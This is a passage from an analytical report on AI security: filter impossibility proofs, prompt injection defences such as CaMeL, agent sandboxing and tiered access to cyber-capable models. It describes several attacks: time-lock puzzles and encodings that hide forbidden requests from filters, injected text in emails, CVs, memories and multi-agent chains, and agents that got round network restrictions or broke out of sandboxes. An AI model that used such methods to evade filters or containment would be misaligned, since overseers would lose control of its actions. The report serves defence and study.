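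The argument might work with a different unprovable truth. Before his proof, Vassilev gives the example of the statement that *x* is a prompt the policy deems unacceptable. If some true statements of this kind had no proof, a filter that blocked only what it could prove unacceptable would let some bad prompts through. But his proof doesn't show that such statements exist. In fact, the search program in step 3 has to go through the blocked prompts, so as written it must be able to identify them, and a program that can do that is already an exact filter for the policy. A cautious filter could also block whatever it can't prove acceptable, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults suggests.

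Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement that the checker rejects is false, so the checker is right to reject it and has not missed a true statement.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the proof. Amer and colleagues discuss more than a dozen related results but do not cite the proof.

NIST's conclusion may well be true of chatbots that answer open-ended questions, but the evidence for that is the record of successful attacks, not the proof. The practical advice doesn't depend on the proof either. Vassilev recommends searching continually for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy to cover them. NIST's announcement adds operational resilience, which means limiting the damage and recovering quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new weakness take more resources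 than attackers have. This is sensible, but updates will make that search harder only if they block more than the exact prompts testers found. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones.

### Codes and combinations

In the Amer theorem, a policy is a fixed set of strings. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a policy that also depends on what the user can do with an output. It argues that a policy forbidding a text should also forbid any encrypted copy the user can decrypt.

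They use this to derive an impossibility result that holds even for outputs of limited length. Suppose a policy forbids some outputs and permits others. For any permitted output, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that output. If the model can apply any code a user describes, and the filter doesn't know which codes the user has, the permitted output might be an encoded version of the forbidden text, so the policy would have to forbid it too. The same applies to every permitted output, so the policy ends up either forbidding everything or permitting everything.

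The logic is valid, but the standard is strict, because it rules out any output for which the reader might have a suitable code. The user would also need a code that makes an answer they haven't seen look harmless. A more ordinary code produces gibberish, which a filter can block. Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers usually don't know which outputs the filter permits, and that their result doesn't cover filters that consider the user's input together with the output, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

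Their other argument, about what they call mosaic prompts, is more troubling in practice. A user can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. Malware, for instance, can consist of functions that each have ordinary uses. Each output is permitted, so even a filter that enforces its policy exactly lets them all through. The operators of the Hephaestus hacking toolkit split up their campaigns in a similar way.

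Even a filter that allows only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no", could leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 8,000 questions. The model would have to work out the forbidden text and report each bit correctly, and any input filter would have to let the questions through. Builders of the older guards between networks faced the same problem.

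Mosaic prompts are also limited, because the user has to know how the pieces fit together. Any forbidden text consists of permitted letters, for example, but a chatbot that supplies the alphabet doesn't help the user produce that text, because they would already need to know it to arrange the letters. How much a mosaic helps therefore depends on how much of the difficulty is in getting the pieces rather than assembling them. Glukhov and colleagues say that people have to assess this case by case, and conclude that developers should treat harmful output as a security problem, using measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring an account could reveal a pattern, such as 8,000 strange questions, that no single output shows.

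### Filters that are much faster than the model

Companies want filters to be cheap to run, so a filter usually does far less computation than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this difference. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

In the best-known design, the maker multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is

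*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone who doesn't know the primes apparently has to square *r* again and again, *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. The maker can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *t* is a billion and *n* has 2,048 bits, the solver needs a billion squarings and the maker about 3,000 multiplications.

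Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker can hide a forbidden request behind such a puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and obey the request, while a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which means that some calculations really can't be hurried. Cryptographers believe this but haven't proved it. Quantum computers would break the design above, though there are candidates that might survive them.
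- One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The version published in 2026, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, states this assumption explicitly.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model and can't see the model's parameters when in use.
- Harmless prompts are varied enough to hide among.
- The model is one that looks for these puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds.

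The last assumption limits the result most. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that any commercial chatbot is one. Ball and colleagues admit that the model's behaviour may seem contrived, but argue that an outside body filtering models it can't inspect needs a filter that works on all of them, so a single bad model refutes a general guarantee. This is a good answer for a regulator who wants one filter for every model, but it matters less to a company filtering a model it trained itself.

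The 2025 version also proves two stronger results against slower filters, both of which require a model that cooperates with attackers. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, no filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, any practical amount of time) can recognise the attacker's prompts, provided one-way functions exist. The same holds if the model has a published encryption key, provided secure public-key encryption exists.

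They prove a similar theorem about output filters, including those that do more computation than the model. The theorem assumes that neither the filter nor the model can consult the standard that determines whether an answer is harmful. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. So the theorem has little bearing on a plainly written recipe for a poison. It is more relevant to their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

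Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, but this is too strong because their theorems are about specially constructed models. The theorems better support their narrower conclusion that nobody can guarantee the safety of every model by filtering it from outside with much less computation than the model uses. In the 2026 version, they add that government auditors should therefore have access to models' parameters.

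The theorem doesn't cover a probe like Anthropic's, which reads the model's activations. Such a probe might detect a request after the model has unlocked it, though only testing could show whether it does.

### How much error has to remain?

Real models have a maximum output length, so they aren't full generators, and the Amer theorem doesn't apply to them directly. If a model chooses from 50,000 tokens and stops after 1,000, it has about 10^4,699 possible outputs of that length. That number is enormous but finite, so a table with the correct verdict for every output would, in principle, be an exact guard.

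Nobody could store such a table, and filling it in would be just as hard. Consider a short program that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture about whole numbers and deletes a database if it finds one. The program is either harmful or harmless, so the table has a correct entry for it, but nobody can know which entry is correct without settling the conjecture. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can take a length limit and produce the right guard for it. They add that this doesn't show that the exact guard for any particular system is unavailable, or even hard to compute.

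These theorems also don't rule out a filter that works very well in ordinary use, because they set no minimum for its average error. A guard can misjudge infinitely many strings and still rarely make a mistake in use, if those strings almost never occur. Suppose a finite collection of outputs accounts for more than 99.9 percent of a service's traffic. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in that collection and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1 percent of traffic. Such a guard exists for every policy, including undecidable ones, although no general method can build one for every policy.

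An attacker doesn't send ordinary traffic, though. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit on the damage:

expected loss per use ≥ *α* × *σ* × *λ*

Here *α* is the chance that an adversary is behind a given use of the system, *σ* is the chance that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and *λ* is the least that such an output costs. The formula assumes that no use produces a negative loss. These are some invented examples:

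| Case | *α* | *σ* | *λ* | Expected loss per use, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| Fraud, with a cap on payments | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | $100 | $0.01 |
| Weapon | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $1.00 |
| Weapon, with a better filter | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $0.10 |

The average loss per use is ten times higher in the weapon case than in the fraud case, although adversaries are 100,000 times rarer and each is less likely to succeed. On a service with 10 million uses a day, an adversary would succeed in the weapon case about once every 1,000 days. A filter's average error on ordinary traffic would be almost useless for estimating that risk, because only one use in ten days would come from an adversary. The payment cap in the second row reduces the loss without improving the filter.

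The formula's accuracy depends on its inputs. Red-team tests can estimate *σ* for a particular kind of attacker, but *α* and *λ* are often guesses, especially for rare disasters. The formula also leaves out the downside of blocking harmless requests. Amer and colleagues argue that blocking them can affect safety, since a filter might withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs, though their theorem doesn't show how often that happens.

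They recommend that policymakers stop writing rules that forbid a system from ever producing a kind of output defined by its meaning or effect. A better rule would state a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to and the adversary it assumes. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery partly meets this standard because it tolerates some failures, but it specifies neither a rate nor an adversary.

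## What does security by design guarantee when an AI agent can act?

An agent's model can only output requests for actions, and ordinary software carries them out. Rules in that software can prevent some kinds of harm altogether, but not others, and they often make the agent less useful.

### One stream of text

Website programmers met a similar problem in the 1990s. If a site built its database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the database could run part of that text as a command. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command first, with a marked slot for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database then never treats that text as a command.

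In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's NCSC in December 2025, technical director David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous, although they look like the same mistake. In his example, a recruitment system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. A prompt has no separate slot for data, so the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instruction, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow the hidden one. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

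That is a judgement about current language models and has not been proved. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) list as an open question whether anyone can build a practical model that provably keeps instructions and data apart. They add that strict separation might be too restrictive, because agents are useful partly for picking up new instructions as they work, such as how to use an unfamiliar tool. A model that could spot every instruction in a web page would still have to decide which to follow.

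David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more privileges than the person asking it for something, and uses them on that person's behalf. If outsiders can write text that an agent reads, its designer should assume that they can use every tool the agent has. The designer should then concentrate on limiting those tools with deterministic software, and if the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. They want security rules to hold whether a bad action comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own objectives.

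### Three conditions from 1972

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's view that adding security to existing systems would not solve this problem and that designers had to build it in from the start. The study is the classic source for the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access a program attempts. An action monitor for an AI agent applies the same idea. The mechanism must be impossible to bypass, resistant to tampering, and small or well structured enough for someone to evaluate, according to the summary in *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026).

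An agent with five simple tools and no other way to act can meet the first condition, because its platform handles every tool call. This is much harder when one tool is a command line or a browser. A single command can read files, start other programs and open network connections. The operating system can detect each of these events, but not that one of them amounts to sending a contract to a competitor. A checker at the level of the tool call has more information about the purpose but may not detect what the command does once it is running. Christodorescu and colleagues analyse eleven real attacks on AI products and find that some requests escaped checking in three of them, including one on Microsoft Copilot.

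An attacker can tamper with the system by altering information it trusts, without changing the monitor's code. In one of the eleven attacks, text planted in a website or document got into the ChatGPT macOS app's saved memories, which are supposed to hold the user's own preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. A coding agent that can edit the file listing its own permissions would have the same weakness.

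A rule that a tool returns only the logged-in customer's records may fit in a few lines, but it also depends on the operating system, the sandbox and any shared service the agent can reach, all of which are large. Some platforms instead use a second language model to assess whether an action looks safe. Nobody can verify this model, because there is no exact specification of which actions it will allow. It is a filter on actions, and it is worth having because it may catch harms that nobody wrote a rule for.

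A narrow agent can therefore meet all three conditions, but a general-purpose agent with a command line, a browser and memory will probably fail at least one.

### Permissions and credentials

Under least privilege, an agent that summarises email can read the inbox but not delete from it. The agent proves its right to read with a credential, usually a secret string of characters. If the credential expires after a few minutes, a thief can use a stolen copy only briefly, and the agent doesn't keep its access while idle. But expiry doesn't limit what an agent under an attacker's influence can do in those few minutes.

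A credential can also be limited to a single action, as *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* proposes for financial agents. The model proposes a specific action, and separate software checks it against current policy. If the action passes, the agent gets a temporary authorisation for that action only. An authorisation to pay one supplier $200, for example, could not be used to pay anyone else.

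It is hard to know in advance which permissions an agent needs. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that with a language model there is no program to write such a list for. The user describes a task in a sentence, and the task may change halfway through. An operator can grant permissions broad enough for anything the user might ask, which defeats the purpose of limiting them, or have a model work out narrower ones from each request. But the model may get them wrong. Words like "sensitive" have no formal definition, and Christodorescu and colleagues say that checking whether a formal policy matches what someone meant in ordinary language is an unsolved problem.

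David C describes a simpler rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could already do. Software can enforce this rule because it depends on where text came from, not what it contains. But the rule would also prevent much of what people want from an assistant, such as answering a customer's email with details from a private file.

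Permission rules have one advantage over training. If the rules keep the same meaning and the software enforces them correctly, removing a permission never allows an action that was already forbidden. Retraining a model to refuse one action does not guarantee that it will still refuse the others it refused before.

### Sandboxes and network limits

When an agent writes and runs its own code, nobody can list in advance what the code will do. A sandbox limits which files, programs and machines the code can reach. A network limit inside the sandbox typically blocks every outgoing connection except those on an approved list. An agent that can't connect to anything outside the sandbox can't send files to an attacker, but it can still damage whatever is inside.

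A sandbox controls access to information but not what happens to it afterwards. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider an agent that answers questions about a company's databases by writing and running Python code. They expect a sandbox to protect the company's live systems from that code without making the agent less useful. But the agent's answers have to leave the sandbox, and they can contain data that the person asking shouldn't see.

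Exceptions to the limits also create security weaknesses. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly let one network command run without approval. Text hidden in a code file could get the agent to leak secret keys using that command. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages.

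Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the containment was incomplete, and they reject the conclusion some people draw from such incidents, that a sufficiently capable model will always find a way out. The package service broke known principles, they say, because it could make outside requests on the agents' behalf and let supposedly isolated agents exchange messages. They concede that complete containment is difficult to build and check when it relies on large general-purpose services, which many companies find hard to avoid.

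Research has paid little attention to this part of the problem. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66 percent concerned hostile input such as prompt injections and jailbreaks, while four papers (4.7 percent) concerned tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escape. Papers on attacks outnumbered those on defences by 3.9 to 1. One reviewer classified most of the papers, but small errors wouldn't close a gap this large.

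### Separating the reader from the actor

Another approach is to let untrusted text reach only a component that can't act on it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through the data, but the agent can't use what it finds |
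| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Distort what the quarantined model writes |
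| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Distort values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier step, such as which database query runs |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file may be misclassified and sent to accounts, but it can't cause any other file to be sent. An attacker could get the same result with a fake invoice.

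A fixed plan gives weaker protection when its steps are powerful. If the plan is to search for files and move them, and untrusted text influences which files the agent moves and where, the agent could move private files to a public drive while still following the plan.

All six designs work by making the agent less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

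### How CaMeL works

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs with a record of where each piece of data came from. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose Dana asks her email assistant to summarise today's messages and send the summary to her colleague Priya. One message, from a stranger, contains text that tells the assistant to forward Dana's private files to an outside address. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describe how CaMeL would handle this:

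1. A planning model receives Dana's request and a description of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, such as:

```
emails = read_inbox("today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
send_email(to="Priya", body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model may well obey the stranger, but it has no tools, so it can only return a bad summary.
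4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The summary depends on the emails, so it inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a Python function that checks the call's contents and labels. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

The first three steps provide what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. If *q* is Dana's request, *d* is all the untrusted data and *P*(*q*) is the program that the planner wrote, then

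tool calls made(*q*, *d*) ∈ paths through *P*(*q*), for every *d*

The program depends on *q* but not on *d*, because the planner never received *d*. Dana's program has no step that opens her files, so no email can make the assistant open them, whatever its wording. This is a strict guarantee, and it holds even if an email manipulates the quarantined model.

Untrusted text can still determine which of its existing paths the program takes. If the plan is to phone Dana when a message is urgent, a stranger can trigger the phone call by sending a message that seems urgent. The text can also change the contents of a permitted tool call, such as the wording of the summary. Only the labels and policies in the last two steps can stop that.

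### Gaps in the tracking

The labels are harder to get right. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, meaning no proof that its tracking catches every flow of data it should. CaMeL's creators call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter updates a variable's label when a secret causes the program to change the variable, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, even though that can reveal just as much. CaMeL also treats the result of inserting an untrusted value into fixed text as trusted. When a run fails, CaMeL retries in a loop that it does not track. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

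An alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every step passes the labels on. A proof checked with the software Lean shows that the language has a property called noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, then everything the program does at the trusted level has the same probabilities in both, apart from whether the run finishes. This is stronger than control-flow integrity, under which a stranger's input could still affect trusted actions, such as making the phone ring.

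It would also rule out a lot of useful work, so the language lets a program declare that a particular untrusted value is acceptable for a trusted purpose. Each exception weakens the guarantee, but it is written in the program, where a reviewer can find it. Without such exceptions, even a plan written by a fully compromised model can't violate the policy, provided the developer has labelled every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

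### What the protection does to usefulness

AgentDojo is a standard test of prompt injection against agents. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals in four simulated settings: office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. Testers measure how many tasks the agent completes and how often an attack succeeds.

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, evaluations on AgentDojo show CaMeL to be much more secure than defences such as spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and found a much larger loss when the security policies were on. The table includes Randori, the agent they built in LLMbda.

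| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that failed, of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 430 of 432 |
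| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 432 of 432 |

Turning the policies on roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed, and stopped attacks that had succeeded in fewer than 1 percent of runs without them. This is weak evidence against the policies, because the test hardly exercises them. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so separating the planner from the data is generally enough to defeat it. The test also has only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error on usefulness are around 20 percentage points or more.

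Most of the lost tasks fail because they require untrusted text to determine an action, which a strict policy forbids. For example, paying a bill described in a file lets the file's text determine the payment. Randori recovers some of these tasks because its planner can approve specific data flows before it reads anything untrusted. It also tests its program in a simulated environment, so it can repair errors without reading real data.

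Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The labels correctly recorded that the request came from an untrusted file, but a genuine bill would have had the same label. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind, which CaMeL's threat model excludes.

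A similar task showed that control-flow integrity protects less when the plan allows more actions. The user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. With policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could then direct the agent without making it deviate from its plan.

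Separating the planner from the data makes an agent less useful, even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which several agents work together. Giving each agent its own CaMeL, with no policies, lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In most failures, the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data that revealed the need for another step. Better planning may reduce this loss, but not every such step can be predicted.

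### When one agent instructs another

The same team found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when secured agents work together. In their test, a coordinating agent obtained details of job applicants from a database agent, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. Text planted in the database made the messaging agent also email the details to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator had both treated the text as data, but the coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, whose planner treats its instructions as trusted.

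Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents lacks control-flow integrity if even one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy resembles the parameterised query. Each agent passes instructions and data to the next through separate channels, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering the instructions.

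They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 percent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and in none with the separate channels. On the maintenance tasks, the change reduced usefulness by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The team suggests this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than real immunity. The new system also has some of the tracking gaps that Garby and colleagues found, so its current code offers weaker security than the design does on paper.

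### Three defences for Dana's email

Dana's firm could choose a simpler defence than CaMeL, such as filtering incoming email for hidden instructions or letting the assistant send mail only to addresses inside the firm.

| What happens | Filter on incoming email | Rule: send only inside the firm | CaMeL with a policy on private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the summary task, the stranger's text asks for Dana's files | Stops it if it recognises the text | Stops the files leaving by email | Stops it, because the plan never opens the files |
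| The stranger's text makes the summary tell Priya to approve a payment | May miss it | Allows it | Allows it, unless another policy bars strangers' text |
| Dana asks for a reply to a supplier, whose email asks for more than she meant to share | Probably allows it, because the email looks ordinary | Stops the reply | Stops it if the supplier may not read the file |
| Dana wants to send the supplier a contract | Normally allows it | Stops it wrongly | Stops it wrongly, unless the label lists the supplier as a reader |

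The filter is easy to add and rarely gets in Dana's way. But its protection depends on how the attack is worded, and Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested. The permission rule works regardless of the wording, but it treats every outsider alike. It also assumes that internal mail is safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against this assumption because an attacker may want the assistant to send a colleague a misleading request.

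CaMeL's plan for Dana's summary never opens her files because the task doesn't need them. Replying to the supplier does require her files, and the supplier's own email helps determine what the assistant searches for. Control-flow integrity doesn't help in that case, so security depends on the labels and the policy. The interpreter could ask Dana to approve the reply, which works if she reads it carefully.

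### What stays unprotected

An action monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly, as Amer and colleagues showed, but it blocks only what someone has put on the list. An agent with permission to delete old backups can delete the wrong ones without violating any rule, whether an attacker misled it or it made a mistake. A cap on payments can still limit the loss, and for many businesses a firm limit is worth more than a low but uncertain failure rate.

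The approved list itself can be wrong. The command that leaked keys from Claude Code was on it, so software that enforced the list perfectly would still have let the command run. An administrator may label a confidential folder as public, and data-flow tracking will then allow anyone to receive it. A flaw in the sandbox or the operating system is worse, because it can invalidate every rule that depends on it.

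None of these measures checks whether a text is true. Priya may believe a false payment request in a summary and approve it, since she has the authority to do so. The quarantined model can also hide data in a message using invisible characters, so even a careful reader may miss the leak. Tracking can block the message if the hidden data has a label the recipient isn't cleared for, but it can't protect people from false statements they are allowed to receive.

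### What deployed products use

Deployed products use some of these measures, often in a weaker form. Christodorescu and colleagues, citing Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, report that Claude Code combines permission rules, a model that assesses actions, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The permission rules are deterministic, and the assessment is a learned filter. The sandbox is the strongest structural measure of the three, but users have to turn it on, so it isn't "secure by default" in the sense of the 2023 guidance.

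Providers also leave some of the security work to their customers. They advise users to enable tools only when needed, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes as a manual form of least privilege. This works only if users remember to turn the tools off again.

Christodorescu and colleagues analysed eleven attacks on products including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and the coding agent Devin. At least six involved excessive permissions, and all eleven involved information flowing where it shouldn't have. These counts don't show how common each weakness is, because the researchers chose the cases to illustrate their argument and the products' makers may since have fixed the flaws. Still, the attacks suggest that a wide range of products lacked the control over data flows that CaMeL was built to provide.

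## What does restricting access achieve?

An AI company can restrict who uses a model, which abilities each user gets, who may change the model, and who holds its weights (its parameters). The restriction on weights matters most, because anyone who has them can ignore the other restrictions.

| What the company restricts | Example | How the restriction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to approved defenders only | False identities, stolen or shared accounts, insiders |
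| Which abilities a user gets | Anthropic blocks most biology research on one version of a model and allows approved users to do it on another | Jailbreaks |
| Who may change the model | A developer offers no further training to customers, or checks their training data | Training that wears away refusals |
| Who holds the weights | The model runs only on servers that the company controls | Theft, or a decision to publish |

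### Tiered release in 2026

In a tiered release, most customers get a model with strict safeguards, and a few approved customers get more of its abilities.

On September 1, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first gave access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". According to Fortune (2026), the group includes the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

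OpenAI planned to extend access to Astra through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems, starting with the Daybreak Blue tier. Another tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained specifically for security research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. One of these is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI designed to refuse fewer of the riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence.

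Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of the same model. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for approved users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November, and an older model still answers the requests that Fable blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

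Since Fable and Mythos share their weights, only the safeguards keep Mythos's extra abilities from the public. Anyone who jailbreaks Fable's cyber filters gets much of what an approved organisation gets, without applying, so vetting can't protect these abilities better than the filters do, however careful it is. In June, soon after Anthropic launched the first Fable and Mythos, researchers found a way around the safeguards and the US government imposed export controls, according to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

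During training, Anthropic also limited how much version 5.2 improved at certain kinds of AI research, such as designing better language models. Anthropic says the model is about as good as Opus 5.5 at this research. A jailbreak can't unlock an ability that the model never learned, so this limit doesn't depend on a filter. The limit also applies to approved users, which is a disadvantage when the ability has good uses.

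Google gave different groups access to Argon at different times and with different safeguards. Around the end of September, it began giving the model to members of its Fairwind Program for cyber defenders. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these members and Google's internal teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced wider access on October 13, and Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that developers and paying subscribers could then use the model. The defenders therefore had a head start of about two weeks with Argon itself, though they keep a version with fewer restrictions.

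### Who gets approved, and what gets logged

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on organisations that apply for access, covering their security history and "record of ethical operations". An approved organisation may give access only to its own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and can't share or resell it. Each employee needs an individual login with phishing-resistant authentication, typically a physical key or a device that works only with the genuine website. The organisation must also track how its employees use the model.

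OpenAI has a similar arrangement for security firms that work on other companies' systems. The firm uses the model on its client's behalf, and the client gets no direct access, which keeps the number of accounts down. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says the safeguards "can include" identity verification, a defined scope for each test, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. That wording doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular check.

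Anthropic's 30-day retention of traffic also applies to Fable and Mythos 5.2, except for business customers with an agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data. For these customers, Anthropic is testing a system that automatically monitors records held in the customer's own infrastructure. Help Net Security reports that eligible customers can keep using the models without data retention until they adopt this system. Until then, Anthropic may have no stored conversations to review if one of them misuses a model.

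Logs can also deter misuse if users expect someone to read them, but a log that only the customer reads is weak protection against a dishonest customer.

### How the wrong person gets in

The Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude in 2025 told it that they worked for cybersecurity firms. An identity check makes that lie harder because applicants have to support their claims with evidence. But a state can register a real company, hire real staff and wait a year before applying, so background checks are less likely to exclude an intelligence service than a fraudster in a hurry.

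An honest organisation can also lose control of its account. Phishing-resistant login makes a stolen password nearly useless on its own, but it doesn't help if an attacker controls a computer where an employee is already logged in. Employees may share a session with a colleague who isn't on the approved team. In both cases the AI company sees an approved account, so it has to notice a change in how the account is used.

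Then there are the approved employees themselves. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, puts the number of Fairwind partners at more than 650. Suppose that each has 20 people with access and that each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year (both figures are invented). With 13,000 people, the chance of at least one case is

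1 − 0.9999^13,000 ≈ 73 percent

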